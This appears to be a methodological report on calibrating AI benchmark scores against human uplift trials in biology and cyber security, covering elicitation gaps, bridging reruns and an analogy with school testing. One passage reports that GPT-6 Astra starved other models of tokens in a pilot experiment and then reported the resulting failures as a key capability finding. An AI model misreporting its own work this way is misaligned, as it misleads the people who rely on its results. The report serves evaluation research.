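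Pricing AI computing in money allows comparison with human work, but the comparison soon becomes outdated. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $130 of computing today, or 2.6 hours of human work at $50 an hour, would cost $10 a year later, or 12 minutes of work. Clock time depends on the provider, because the same model runs faster on some companies' servers than on others.

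Evaluators count tokens differently. Some published limits for Humanity's Last Exam cover only the model's output, while McFadyen and colleagues also count its input. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens of history at each step and the evaluator counts them every time, 50 steps use 5 million tokens, even if the model writes very little.

An evaluator can avoid converting between tokens and hours by plotting benchmark performance against tokens and anchor-study performance against hours. METR tried plotting performance against hours in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

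The evaluator then reads each curve at the budget the target attacker would have. In the invented trial of model M, participants worked 12 hours a week for eight weeks, or 96 hours, while the target attacker would have 20 hours a week, or 160 hours. If the trial recorded when each person succeeded, the evaluator can calculate the slope at the cap in hours instead of tokens. Suppose that 8 per cent had succeeded after 48 hours and 10 per cent after 96. The slope is 2 / 0.301, or about 7 points per tenfold increase in hours, so another 64 hours would add about 1.5 points if the trend continued. But the 2-point rise represents fewer than two of the 80 participants, so the true effect of the extra time could be considerably larger.

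## Estimating how much capability an anchor study draws out

Token budgets and time limits restrict what a trial's participants can get from a model, but participants with the same limits can use it very differently. One novice might photograph a dying cell culture and ask what went wrong, while another types a vague question, gets a vague answer and goes back to YouTube. Logs record how many tokens each novice used, but not what a better question would have produced, so evaluators have to estimate the anchor shortfall, v, from indirect signs.

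### Signs of an under-elicited anchor

Each sign in the table suggests that an anchor study drew out too little, but each could also have another cause.

| Sign | Why it suggests weak elicitation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone beats the people using it | They could have copied its answers and done as well | The people and the model had different information, time or grading |
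| People who use the model more don't succeed more | Extra use helps only those who know what to ask | People in difficulty ask more, or the model has little to offer |
| Transcripts show questions that nobody asked | The model might have known the answer | The reviewer has hindsight, or the model would have answered wrongly |
| Training was brief | Good prompting takes practice | The attackers in the safety claim may have no training either |

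Comparing participants with the model alone is most informative on written tasks, because a participant can always paste in the question and submit the model's answer. Anyone who scores lower than the model either never got its best answer or got it and chose something else. Laboratory trials don't allow this comparison because a chatbot can't handle the equipment by itself.

Usage is harder to interpret because nobody assigns it at random. People who send a model the most messages may be those whose experiments keep failing, which can hide a real benefit from heavy use.

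### Novices with models, and models alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and most did a single long task with or without models. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the written questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

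The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The odds ratio corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 on the logit scale.

Even so, the models often did better without the novices. The table shows average scores in per cent, with a dash where the study's text gives no figure. It leaves out one task set, World Class Biology, for the same reason.

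| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) | 31.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) | – |
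| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three tasks | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored almost twice as high as the novices who had access to them. The difference is about 1.0 logit, compared with about 0.7 on LAB-Bench. These figures may underestimate how much capability the novices failed to draw out, since the models answered the written questions from a single prompt with no worked examples. A good scaffold might have raised the models' scores further.

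There is also reason to think the gaps are too large. Zhang and colleagues report that the best single model usually had the highest score, but participants couldn't know in advance which model that would be. They spread their messages over several models, sending about a third to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The score of the models they mostly used would be a fairer benchmark for their skill.

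Humanity's Last Exam seems to show the opposite, but assisted novices beat the best model by only about one question. The study used just 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant per question. The novices' score of 27.8 per cent matches five correct answers, and the best model's score corresponds to about four. The novices also had up to four hours per question and could search the web. A few found the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

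The comparison with experts has a similar weakness. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests where they did better.

Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour design task, differed in so many ways that it provides little evidence of how well people used the models. Every participant received the key published paper and had up to two hours to study it. The models working alone didn't receive the paper, although they could search the web and consistently found suitable literature. The paper probably gave the internet-only group much of the information a model could have provided, which may be why that group scored about the same as the group with model access.

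Two of the four models tested alone on this task refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. The participants' instructions also left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria in the last part. The researchers graded people on the other seven but models on all ten. In the study's appendix, assisted novices beat the average model on this task, but the refusals alone could explain that.

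Some of the novices' losses on other tasks probably came from rejecting good answers. Of the participants with models, 83 per cent tried to check the output, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Training in prompting might help participants who never ask the right question, but it would do little for those who already have the right answer and don't believe it. An evaluator can't just tell participants to trust the model, because following a confident wrong answer in a laboratory can waste a week.

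The participants may have been better at using AI than ordinary novices, since some had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which could search the web and write detailed reports, but they used it on only 37.5 per cent of the tasks where it was available.

Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, so an evaluator can plot their scores against time. On most task sets, the scores of novices with models kept improving, while the others' scores hardly changed. Some of the shortfall on those tasks may therefore come from the time limit.

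### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether models help with physical work. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 per cent) of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the 95 per cent interval for the group with models runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, a width of nearly 2 logits before the evaluator allows for elicitation.

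The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A statistical model fitted after the trial combined all five tasks. It estimated that people with AI models would complete a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Weak use of the AI models lowers this ratio because it reduces the assisted group's success rate and leaves the internet-only group's unchanged. If better prompting had raised the assisted group's success rate by a quarter, the ratio would have been about 1.8.

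Completion rates also leave out partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of them were each reached by a larger share of the assisted group than of the comparison group.

The trial shows several signs of weak elicitation. All participants had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but the exercises were general and included no examples from the study. Forty per cent of the assisted group never uploaded a photograph, although several tasks depend on judging appearance. Over the eight weeks, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. By comparison, the AISI experiment on token budgets allowed a model 5 million tokens for a single exam question, although the two studies may count tokens differently.

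Refusals were probably not the main obstacle. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges). Some also had their biosecurity safeguards removed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Heavier users didn't clearly do better. Hong and colleagues checked this only for the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the later ones. More tokens per session went with somewhat higher odds of success, but the interval was wide (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). For photographs, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52). The researchers took this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, and suggested that effective use may require more prompting skill than the participants had. However, the data are also compatible with a substantial benefit from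 heavier use.

A rough calculation shows how much weak use might matter. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the assisted group succeeded and 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference of 13.5 points. Suppose that only a share s of the assisted group used the models effectively, and that the rest got nothing from them. Then

effect on effective users = observed difference / s

Suppose that s, the share of participants who used the models well, was 60 per cent, which is the share who ever uploaded a photograph. The effect on those people would then be 22.5 points. If everyone had used the models as well and gained as much, about 78 per cent would have succeeded instead of 69, which would make the anchor shortfall about 0.5 logits. The value of s is the least certain part of this estimate, because the number of photographs uploaded didn't predict success. The average effect of 13.5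 points could also be partly due to chance.

In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, and the actual rates were lower for both groups. The tasks were harder than the forecasters had thought, even for the group without AI, so their overestimates aren't good evidence of weak elicitation. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's authors and published by METR, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing it. If the participants got much less from the models than real attackers would, those people may have lowered their estimates too far.

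### Weak elicitation, missing hands-on skill and model error

Hong and colleagues discuss several reasons why models with strong benchmark scores helped so little. An evaluator has to separate these reasons, because only some of them count toward the anchor shortfall.

Weak elicitation can make an anchor study underestimate what the target attackers could achieve whenever those attackers would use the model better than the participants did. The researchers acknowledge that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

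Participants' lack of hands-on skill usually shouldn't count as a failure to draw out the model's capability. If the safety claim is about novices, real attackers would lack the same skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Many also failed a basic exercise in measuring liquids at first, so the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on. But lack of hands-on skill can't explain all the failures, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on skills learned in person.

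Model error is harder to classify. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate. More skilful prompting might not have prevented these errors, but DNA analysis software might have. The errors count towards v if the target attacker has an agent with such software, but are part of the model's limits if the attacker has only a chat window.

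Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The first group's disappointment could have come from the models answering badly or from the participants asking bad questions, and we can't tell which from their opinions.

Transcripts can help more, if reviewers go through the failures one by one and look for the first thing that went wrong. Take the invented trial of model M, in which 8 of 80 novices succeeded and 72 failed. Suppose the reviewers find the following:

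| First thing that went wrong | Participants |
|---|---|
| Never asked the question that mattered | 27 |
| Asked, but M gave a wrong answer | 16 |
| Got the right answer but didn't follow it | 9 |
| Followed the right answer but failed at the bench | 20 |

A reviewer who knows how the experiment should have gone will notice unasked questions everywhere, so the next step is to put those 27 questions to the same version of M. If it answers 18 of them correctly, better use would have given 18 + 9 = 27 more people the right advice. We can only guess how many of them would then have managed the practical work. If 12 had, the success rate would have been 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent, and v would be 1.1 logits. The possible values of v range from zero if none had to about 1.9 if all 27 had.

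The range is wide because hands-on skill limits how much good advice can help. An evaluator could narrow the range by looking at how often participants succeeded once they had correct advice, though those who asked good questions may also have been better at lab work. Participants can also run into a second obstacle after getting past the first, which would make the estimate too high.

Chat logs alone may not show whether a participant followed the AI's advice. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, researchers also recorded how participants interacted with the laboratory equipment, the internet and one another. These observations make it easier to tell whether a participant's difficulty came from asking the AI poor questions or from poor laboratory technique.

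### User skill

Uplift studies are difficult to interpret partly because people are still learning to use AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 in which 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies described the problems they had met. Two of the paper's contributors also worked on the laboratory trial, so the paper isn't wholly independent support for that trial's conclusions.

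The only interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Four hours of training is very little by that standard. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks of practice, but no teacher and no access to the models outside the sessions.

Another interviewee complained that people often confuse two questions. A trial measures how well people can use AI for a task now, while a safety claim often concerns how well they could use the same model some years after its release, when users have become more skilled. A trial with typical 2025 users can therefore measure current capability accurately but greatly underestimate what people could later do with the same model.

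Changes in user skill also affect comparisons between anchors. If each new trial recruits people who are better at using AI than those in the last one, the anchor shortfall shrinks with each generation of models, and the slope of the fitted line includes the users' improvement as well as the models'. If v falls from 1 logit to 0.5 while the proxy score rises by 2, the slope is 0.25 too steep.

The practitioners suggested measuring participants' skill with AI during recruitment, balancing it between groups during random assignment, offering introductory training, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These measures mostly make the comparison within a trial fairer. They make the participants resemble the target attackers only if the evaluator also chooses the skill level with those attackers in mind.

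Hong and colleagues asked about previous experience with AI. They found no clear evidence that it changed the effect of access to models, but they could test this on only one task and might have missed a moderate difference.

### Models that change during the study

A benchmark run takes hours or days and uses one version of a model. In a trial that lasts weeks, participants may gain access to new models partway through. The eight-week laboratory trial ended on 22 August. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they had GPT-5 for about two weeks and Opus 4.1 for less than one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11 per cent of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

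Models can also change less visibly. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests under the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in a trial gets an update at the same time, the comparison between the groups can still be fair. But the result then describes a system that changed over months, and no single proxy score corresponds to it.

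The same difficulty arises when participants choose among several models. If they send a third of their messages to a model that scores 50 per cent on the benchmark and two thirds to one that scores 35, weighting by messages gives a proxy score of 40 per cent, while using the best available model's score gives 50. Choosing one over the other moves the calibration point by 0.4 logits, about as much as a modest change of scaffold would. Message counts are also an imperfect weight, since one answer from the better model may have solved the problem that stopped everyone else.

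As a remedy, the practitioners propose that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, with identifiers for the model and for everything around it, such as system prompts and filters. METR's 2026 pilot on a fine-tuning script avoided part of the problem by assigning each participant to either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. That design links each result to one model, but it prevents participants from checking one model's answer against another's, as real attackers can.

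Trial methods may become more consistent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines adapted from fields that have run such trials for longer, including medicine and economics. In METR's post on the biology trial, the author calls for a separate series of trials to validate benchmarks, because careful long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules.

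### When maintainers judge the code

A software study shows that an anchor can under-elicit capability even when no human participant is using the model. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which normally counts a task as solved if the code passes automated tests.

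The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which changes came from humans and which from AI. They would have accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written ones, so METR scaled all the results to that figure. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

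Here the proxy and the anchor come from the same runs, with identical scaffold, tools and tokens, so an elicitation mismatch can't explain the 24-point difference between them. The difference comes from a stricter standard of success, which a calibration ought to capture.

Both results may still understate what the agents could do under the target conditions. The agents worked in one scaffold and had one attempt at each task. They couldn't revise their code in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't satisfy maintainers, and thinks better prompting and elicitation could probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

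The reasons for rejection give some idea of how much capability better elicitation might recover. Some changes were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which a few instructions or one round of comments might fix. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem despite passing the tests. These failures look more like limits of the models, although feedback might help with them too.

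The mix of reasons also varied by model. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. If a paragraph about style in the prompt would have fixed this, the anchor shortfall was larger for GPT-5 than for the others, and GPT-5's calibration point would be too low.

It is less clear whether the gap between tests and maintainers is changing. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

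### Equal index scores, unequal work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI compared two newer models on tasks from Epoch staff's own work. Hong found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although they had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores were roughly tied, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

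These scores are closer to partial credit than to success rates. If they were success rates, the difference would be about 0.9 logits. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round of the same project, in which a score was the share of an employee's grading criteria that the output met. If only tasks done to an employee's standard counted, both models would have scored zero in November. An evaluator who used this study as an anchor would have to choose between a 17-point difference and no difference.

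A calibration based on the index would give both models the same prediction, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Elicitation could explain the gap. One model's benchmark results differed by up to 1.4 logits between scaffolds with different tools, so a scaffold that suited Fable better than Astra could produce a gap of this size. Alternatively, the index may miss abilities the work requires, such as judgement on open-ended tasks. In that case the gap is real, and matching the scaffolds would not remove it.

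Chance may also contribute, because such studies use few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. In that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 per cent on the work, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index. The Claude model therefore did better at the work in both rounds than its index score would suggest. A repeated difference in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance, but it could reflect either a real strength or a set-up that favours Claude.

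Deciding between these explanations requires a record of how Epoch ran each model. The tasks required models to gather context and use tools, but the October summary doesn't specify the scaffold, token budget or amount of prompting. A model's elicitation can also differ between benchmarks in the index.

The tasks also change. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps a test difficult, but it lowers the scores of strong models.

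In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

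## Rerunning evaluations under matched conditions

When the benchmark runs and the anchor studies elicited models differently, an evaluator can rerun one or both under matched conditions. The easiest option is to rerun the benchmark under the anchor studies' conditions. The evaluator can also rerun the anchor studies under stronger conditions, or run both under the target conditions. Since anchor studies are slow to repeat, it makes sense to check first whether rerunning the benchmark is enough.

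### Which tests to rerun

Rerunning the benchmark is enough if the anchors already meet the target. Suppose the claim is about novices with a chat window, like the participants in the invented trial of model M. M's proxy score should then be the 35 per cent that novices scored with it in a chat window, not the 60 per cent it scored in an agent scaffold. The benchmark scores for the other calibration models and the new model must also come from novices using a chat window.

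If the claim is about people with agents, the same rerun can leave elicitation equally weak in the benchmark and the study. For a later model that also scores 35 in a chat window, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent. That is correct for chat users, but novices with an agent would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

There may be a way around this. If the weak conditions cost as much capability in the anchor study as on the benchmark, then v = b × u_old, and the earlier error formula, b(u_old − u_new) − v, becomes

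prediction − truth = −b × u_new

The error is then zero if the evaluator tests the new model under the target conditions, even though the calibration runs were weaker. In the example, with b = 1, a new model that scores 60 with an agent gets a prediction of 24 per cent, close to the true 25. But this depends on the agent helping as much in the laboratory as on written questions, and the evaluator has to repeat an anchor to check this.

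Rerunning anchors under stronger conditions removes the anchor shortfall. Repeating a trial with human participants may cost millions of dollars, but rerunning a cyber range that a model attacks alone takes only computing, so there is little excuse for leaving that kind of anchor weak. Once the anchors have been rerun, any benchmark runs that used weaker conditions than the new anchors need repeating too.

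Bringing everything to the target conditions gives the cleanest calibration, and it is easier to plan from the start than to arrange afterwards.

Matched conditions need not mean identical settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, recommends scoring all models in the same way. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model can do. If the claim concerns a skilled attacker, the evaluator should therefore match the effort spent on each model. If it concerns novices who type whatever comes to mind, using the same plain interface for every model is probably a better match.

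### A plan for five anchored models

A bridging run on one model measures the effect of the change in conditions for that model only. Runs on two models can show that the effect varies, but not whether it varies with capability or at random. To look for a trend, an evaluator needs runs on at least three models, including the weakest and the strongest.

With five anchored models, all of them are worth bridging. In the invented plan below, novices answer the benchmark questions with each model's help in a chat window, and each model also answers them alone in an agent scaffold. The last column shows how many of 80 novices succeeded in the original trials, which all used chat windows.

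| Model | Benchmark, chat window | Benchmark, agent | Gain in logits | Successes in original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 15% | 24% | 0.6 | 3 |
| C | 21% | 35% | 0.7 | 4 |
| D | 28% | 48% | 0.9 | 6 |
| M | 35% | 60% | 1.0 | 8 |

The gain doubles between the weakest model and the strongest, so subtracting one average gain from every agent score would distort the slope.

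The evaluator should also run the new model under both conditions, because its gain may not follow the pattern seen in other models. Suppose gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, for reasons unrelated to capability. Five bridging runs would then estimate the average gain with a standard error of about 0.18 logits, but a sixth model's gain would still typically differ from that average by about 0.4 logits.

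The plan also repeats one anchor under both conditions. M is the best choice because it is closest in strength to the new model and most likely to still be available. The evaluator recruits 160 new novices and randomly assigns half to a chat window and half to an agent. Repeating only the agent condition and comparing it with last year's trial would be cheaper, but this year's novices may be better at using AI, and that improvement would look like an effect of the agent.

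If 8 of the 80 chat users and 20 of the 80 agent users succeed, the gain in the laboratory is 1.1 logits, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.0. This is close to the benchmark gain of 1.0. The repeated trial would show that agents help in the laboratory, but the gain there could be anywhere from about a fifth of the benchmark gain to twice as large.

### How the US school assessment moved to tablets

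Educational testing has dealt with a similar problem for longer. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what American students know, with mathematics results going back to 1990. In 2017 the National Center for Education Statistics moved the mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets. Comparing the 2017 scores directly with the 2015 paper scores would have mixed changes in learning with the effect of the device.

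NCES therefore gave both versions in 2017. In the sampled schools, some students took the test on paper and others on tablets, though very small schools used only one version, according to NAEP's description of the mathematics assessment. Random assignment made the two groups equivalent. NCES first compared the 2015 and 2017 paper results, using questions that appeared in both years, and then aligned the 2017 tablet results with the 2017 paper results. In an AI calibration, a fresh run under the old conditions serves the same purpose as the 2017 paper test.

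In a letter to Louisiana's school superintendent, NCES (2018) said that about 40,000 students took each test on paper and 150,000 on tablets. In grade 4, the share of correct answers was 5.3 percentage points higher on paper in reading and 3.7 points higher in mathematics. In grade 8, the differences were 1.9 and 2.9 points. Without a comparison of the two formats, these effects would have looked like a decline in learning.

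NAEP used the same design when grade 12 moved to tablets in 2019. Questions might not be equally difficult on a screen, so its analysts gave the tablet scores the same mean and standard deviation as the paper scores, which corrects for a constant shift and a uniform stretch. They then checked that the two sets of scores agreed across the ability range and for groups such as English learners. They also added the uncertainty of the link to the margin of error for trends, a step that is easy to forget in a calibration.

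A correction that works nationally can be wrong for one state, just as an average scaffold effect can be wrong for one model. NCES made 208 comparisons between tablet and paper across states and other jurisdictions. It found 21 significant differences, 2 of which remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and judged the variation largely consistent with sampling error. But at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce only about 10 significant differences, so a few of the 21 may well be real.

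Single cases such as Louisiana's are hard to settle. According to Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results?*, the state's grade 4 scores fell by about 5 points in both reading and mathematics, and its superintendent was concerned about students with little experience of digital tests. After the national correction, NCES estimated that the state's grade 4 students scored 3 points lower on tablets than on paper in reading and half a point higher in mathematics. Tablets might therefore explain much of the fall in reading but none of the fall in mathematics. With only about 500 students per state taking each test on paper, neither difference was statistically significant.

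AI evaluators can give the same model both versions of a test, which is one advantage over NAEP, where each student took only one. *The TIMSS 2019 Item Equivalence Study* (Fishbein, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial for an international study called TIMSS, in which more than 26,000 students took both versions in balanced order. If each run starts afresh, a model retains nothing from the first.

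Each benchmark probably needs its own bridge study. *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, which covers about 930,000 NAEP students, found that the effect of switching from paper to digital tests differed by grade and subject but was largely consistent across the questions within a test. If AI benchmarks behave similarly, rerunning a sample of tasks could be enough for one benchmark, but the result wouldn't carry over to another.

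Bridge studies can also fail. In the 2017 writing test, grade 8 students on tablets did worse than those on laptops in either 2011 or 2017. NCES's *2017 Writing* explains that the comparison could not show whether this was due to the device or the students' writing skill. Grade 4 had no earlier full digital test, only a pilot study. An evaluator who has never run the benchmark under the old conditions is in much the same position.

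When NAEP changed devices again in 2024, it kept just over half of the grade 12 students on the old tablets so it could still report trends if the link to Chromebooks failed. In *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*, Donoghue and Xu found no significant difference between devices, so the precaution turned out to be unnecessary. A white paper from the research organisation AIR mentions the option of a new bridge study whenever the device or interface changes. AI scaffolds change much more often than school tablets, so an evaluator might run bridge studies only for changes that could plausibly affect the prediction.

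### The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol

Bringing a test up to the target conditions requires improving the elicitation, and careless tuning can make the scores meaningless. The AISI protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist meant to prevent this. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, such as tuning a prompt on the questions that will later measure its effect, and against differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing. For a bridging run, the natural baseline is the same model on the same tasks under the anchor's conditions.

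The International Network's guide refers readers to AISI's protocol and recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets. Evaluators explore by hand on 2 to 5 tasks, tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

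For a calibration, the usual split may leave too few tasks for the final score. Keeping a quarter of a 71-task benchmark for that score leaves about 18 tasks, and a score near 50 per cent then has a standard error of about 12 points. Tuning on a different set of similar tasks may be better, because the whole benchmark can then be used for measurement.

AISI's published summary gives no numerical rule for when to stop, so researchers have to judge when they have tried enough prompting techniques. A calibration needs a firmer rule, because stopping early on the new model will make it look safer. One workable rule is to give every model the same number of working hours, and to stop sooner only if several changes in a row fail to raise the tuning score by more than its standard error. The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing any of the new model's results.

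AISI researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. The International Network also wants a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings that evaluators tried and discarded. These records show a reviewer whether one model received forty rounds of tuning and another three. The guide warns that companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, so the benchmark and the anchor should use the same provider where possible.

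### Tuning on the proxy alone

Even with separate tuning and test tasks, improving a scaffold on the benchmark can create a new mismatch. Suppose engineers tune an agent on hacking puzzles and find that it does better when told to search for a short text string in a particular format, because every puzzle hides one. The instruction also works on the held-out puzzles, so it passes the test for overfitting, but it may be useless on a full network, where the attacker has to move between machines.

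If the tuned scaffold adds 0.5 logits on the puzzles and 0.1 on the network (with b = 1), it introduces a 0.4-logit difference unrelated to the models. When only the new model gets the tuned scaffold, the prediction is too high, which at least errs towards caution. A scaffold that engineers tuned on the older models is more worrying, because it may suit those models better than the new one. The new model's score and predicted risk would then be too low.

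To avoid this, evaluators can tune the scaffold on tasks that resemble both the anchor and the proxy, then freeze it and use it for both. If the anchor is too expensive to repeat, they can at least use a second benchmark with longer tasks to check whether the improvement carries over.

### Hacking puzzles and a cyber range

AISI's cyber tests come close to a matched pair. McFadyen and colleagues describe the conditions for the 71 capture-the-flag puzzles and for The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network.

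| Condition | Hacking puzzles | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 71 separate puzzles | One attack with 32 steps |
| Token cap per attempt | 50 million | 100 million |
| Attempts | Five per puzzle | Five |
| Long runs | Model summarises earlier work | Model summarises earlier work |
| User | None | None |
| Score | Captured the flag or not | Share of steps completed |

The results don't depend on human skill, and the caps differ by only a factor of two. All five models with range results also attempted the puzzles. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports full-budget range results for two more of the puzzle models, so a calibration could use seven data points.

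The token caps differ more than they appear to, because a model can spend 50 million tokens on one puzzle, while 100 million tokens spread over 32 steps averages only about 3 million per step. That average is a crude guide, since some steps are presumably easy and need far fewer tokens. An evaluator could read the puzzle curves at both 3 million and 50 million tokens, fit the calibration to each, and see how much the predictions differ.

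The tools may also differ between the two evaluations. The agent on the range had Kali Linux, a collection of hacking software, and other specialised tools, so the evaluator would need to check that the puzzle runs had the same ones. The range is also a single task, so one awkward step can hold back an otherwise capable model, whereas such accidents average out over seventy-one puzzles.

The model version has to match too. In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model did so in 6 of 10. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete. Pairing the earlier checkpoint's puzzle score with the newer checkpoint's range result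 would bring back a mismatch, even though both results carry the same model name.

Raising the proxy's token budget to match the larger one can also push its scores to the maximum. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking tests on every attempt. More tokens can't raise those scores, so the proxy would no longer distinguish between the strongest models, which the calibration needs it to do. The evaluator would have to add harder tasks.

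Both tests also remain weak evidence about some targets. All ten models were still improving when they reached the budget cap on the puzzles, and three of the five were still improving at the cap on the range, so an attacker with a larger budget could get more from most of them. The range is also easier than a well-defended network because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Matching the elicitation would not remove that difference, because it is in the task itself.

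### Conditions that no rerun can match

For laboratory anchors, part of the difference will always remain. A benchmark can't include the hands-on work of keeping cells alive. Motivation is also hard to reproduce. Most people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good results, while a real attacker might care intensely about succeeding. A benchmark also can't reproduce months of effort, in which people learn from failed experiments and get better at asking for help.

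Having people take the benchmark with a model's help, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, would partly fix the mismatch. The benchmark would then measure a person and a model together, as the laboratory trial does, and its scores would reflect the losses when people ask poor questions or ignore the model's advice. The trial's participants could take the benchmark in the first and last weeks, which would also show how much they had learned.

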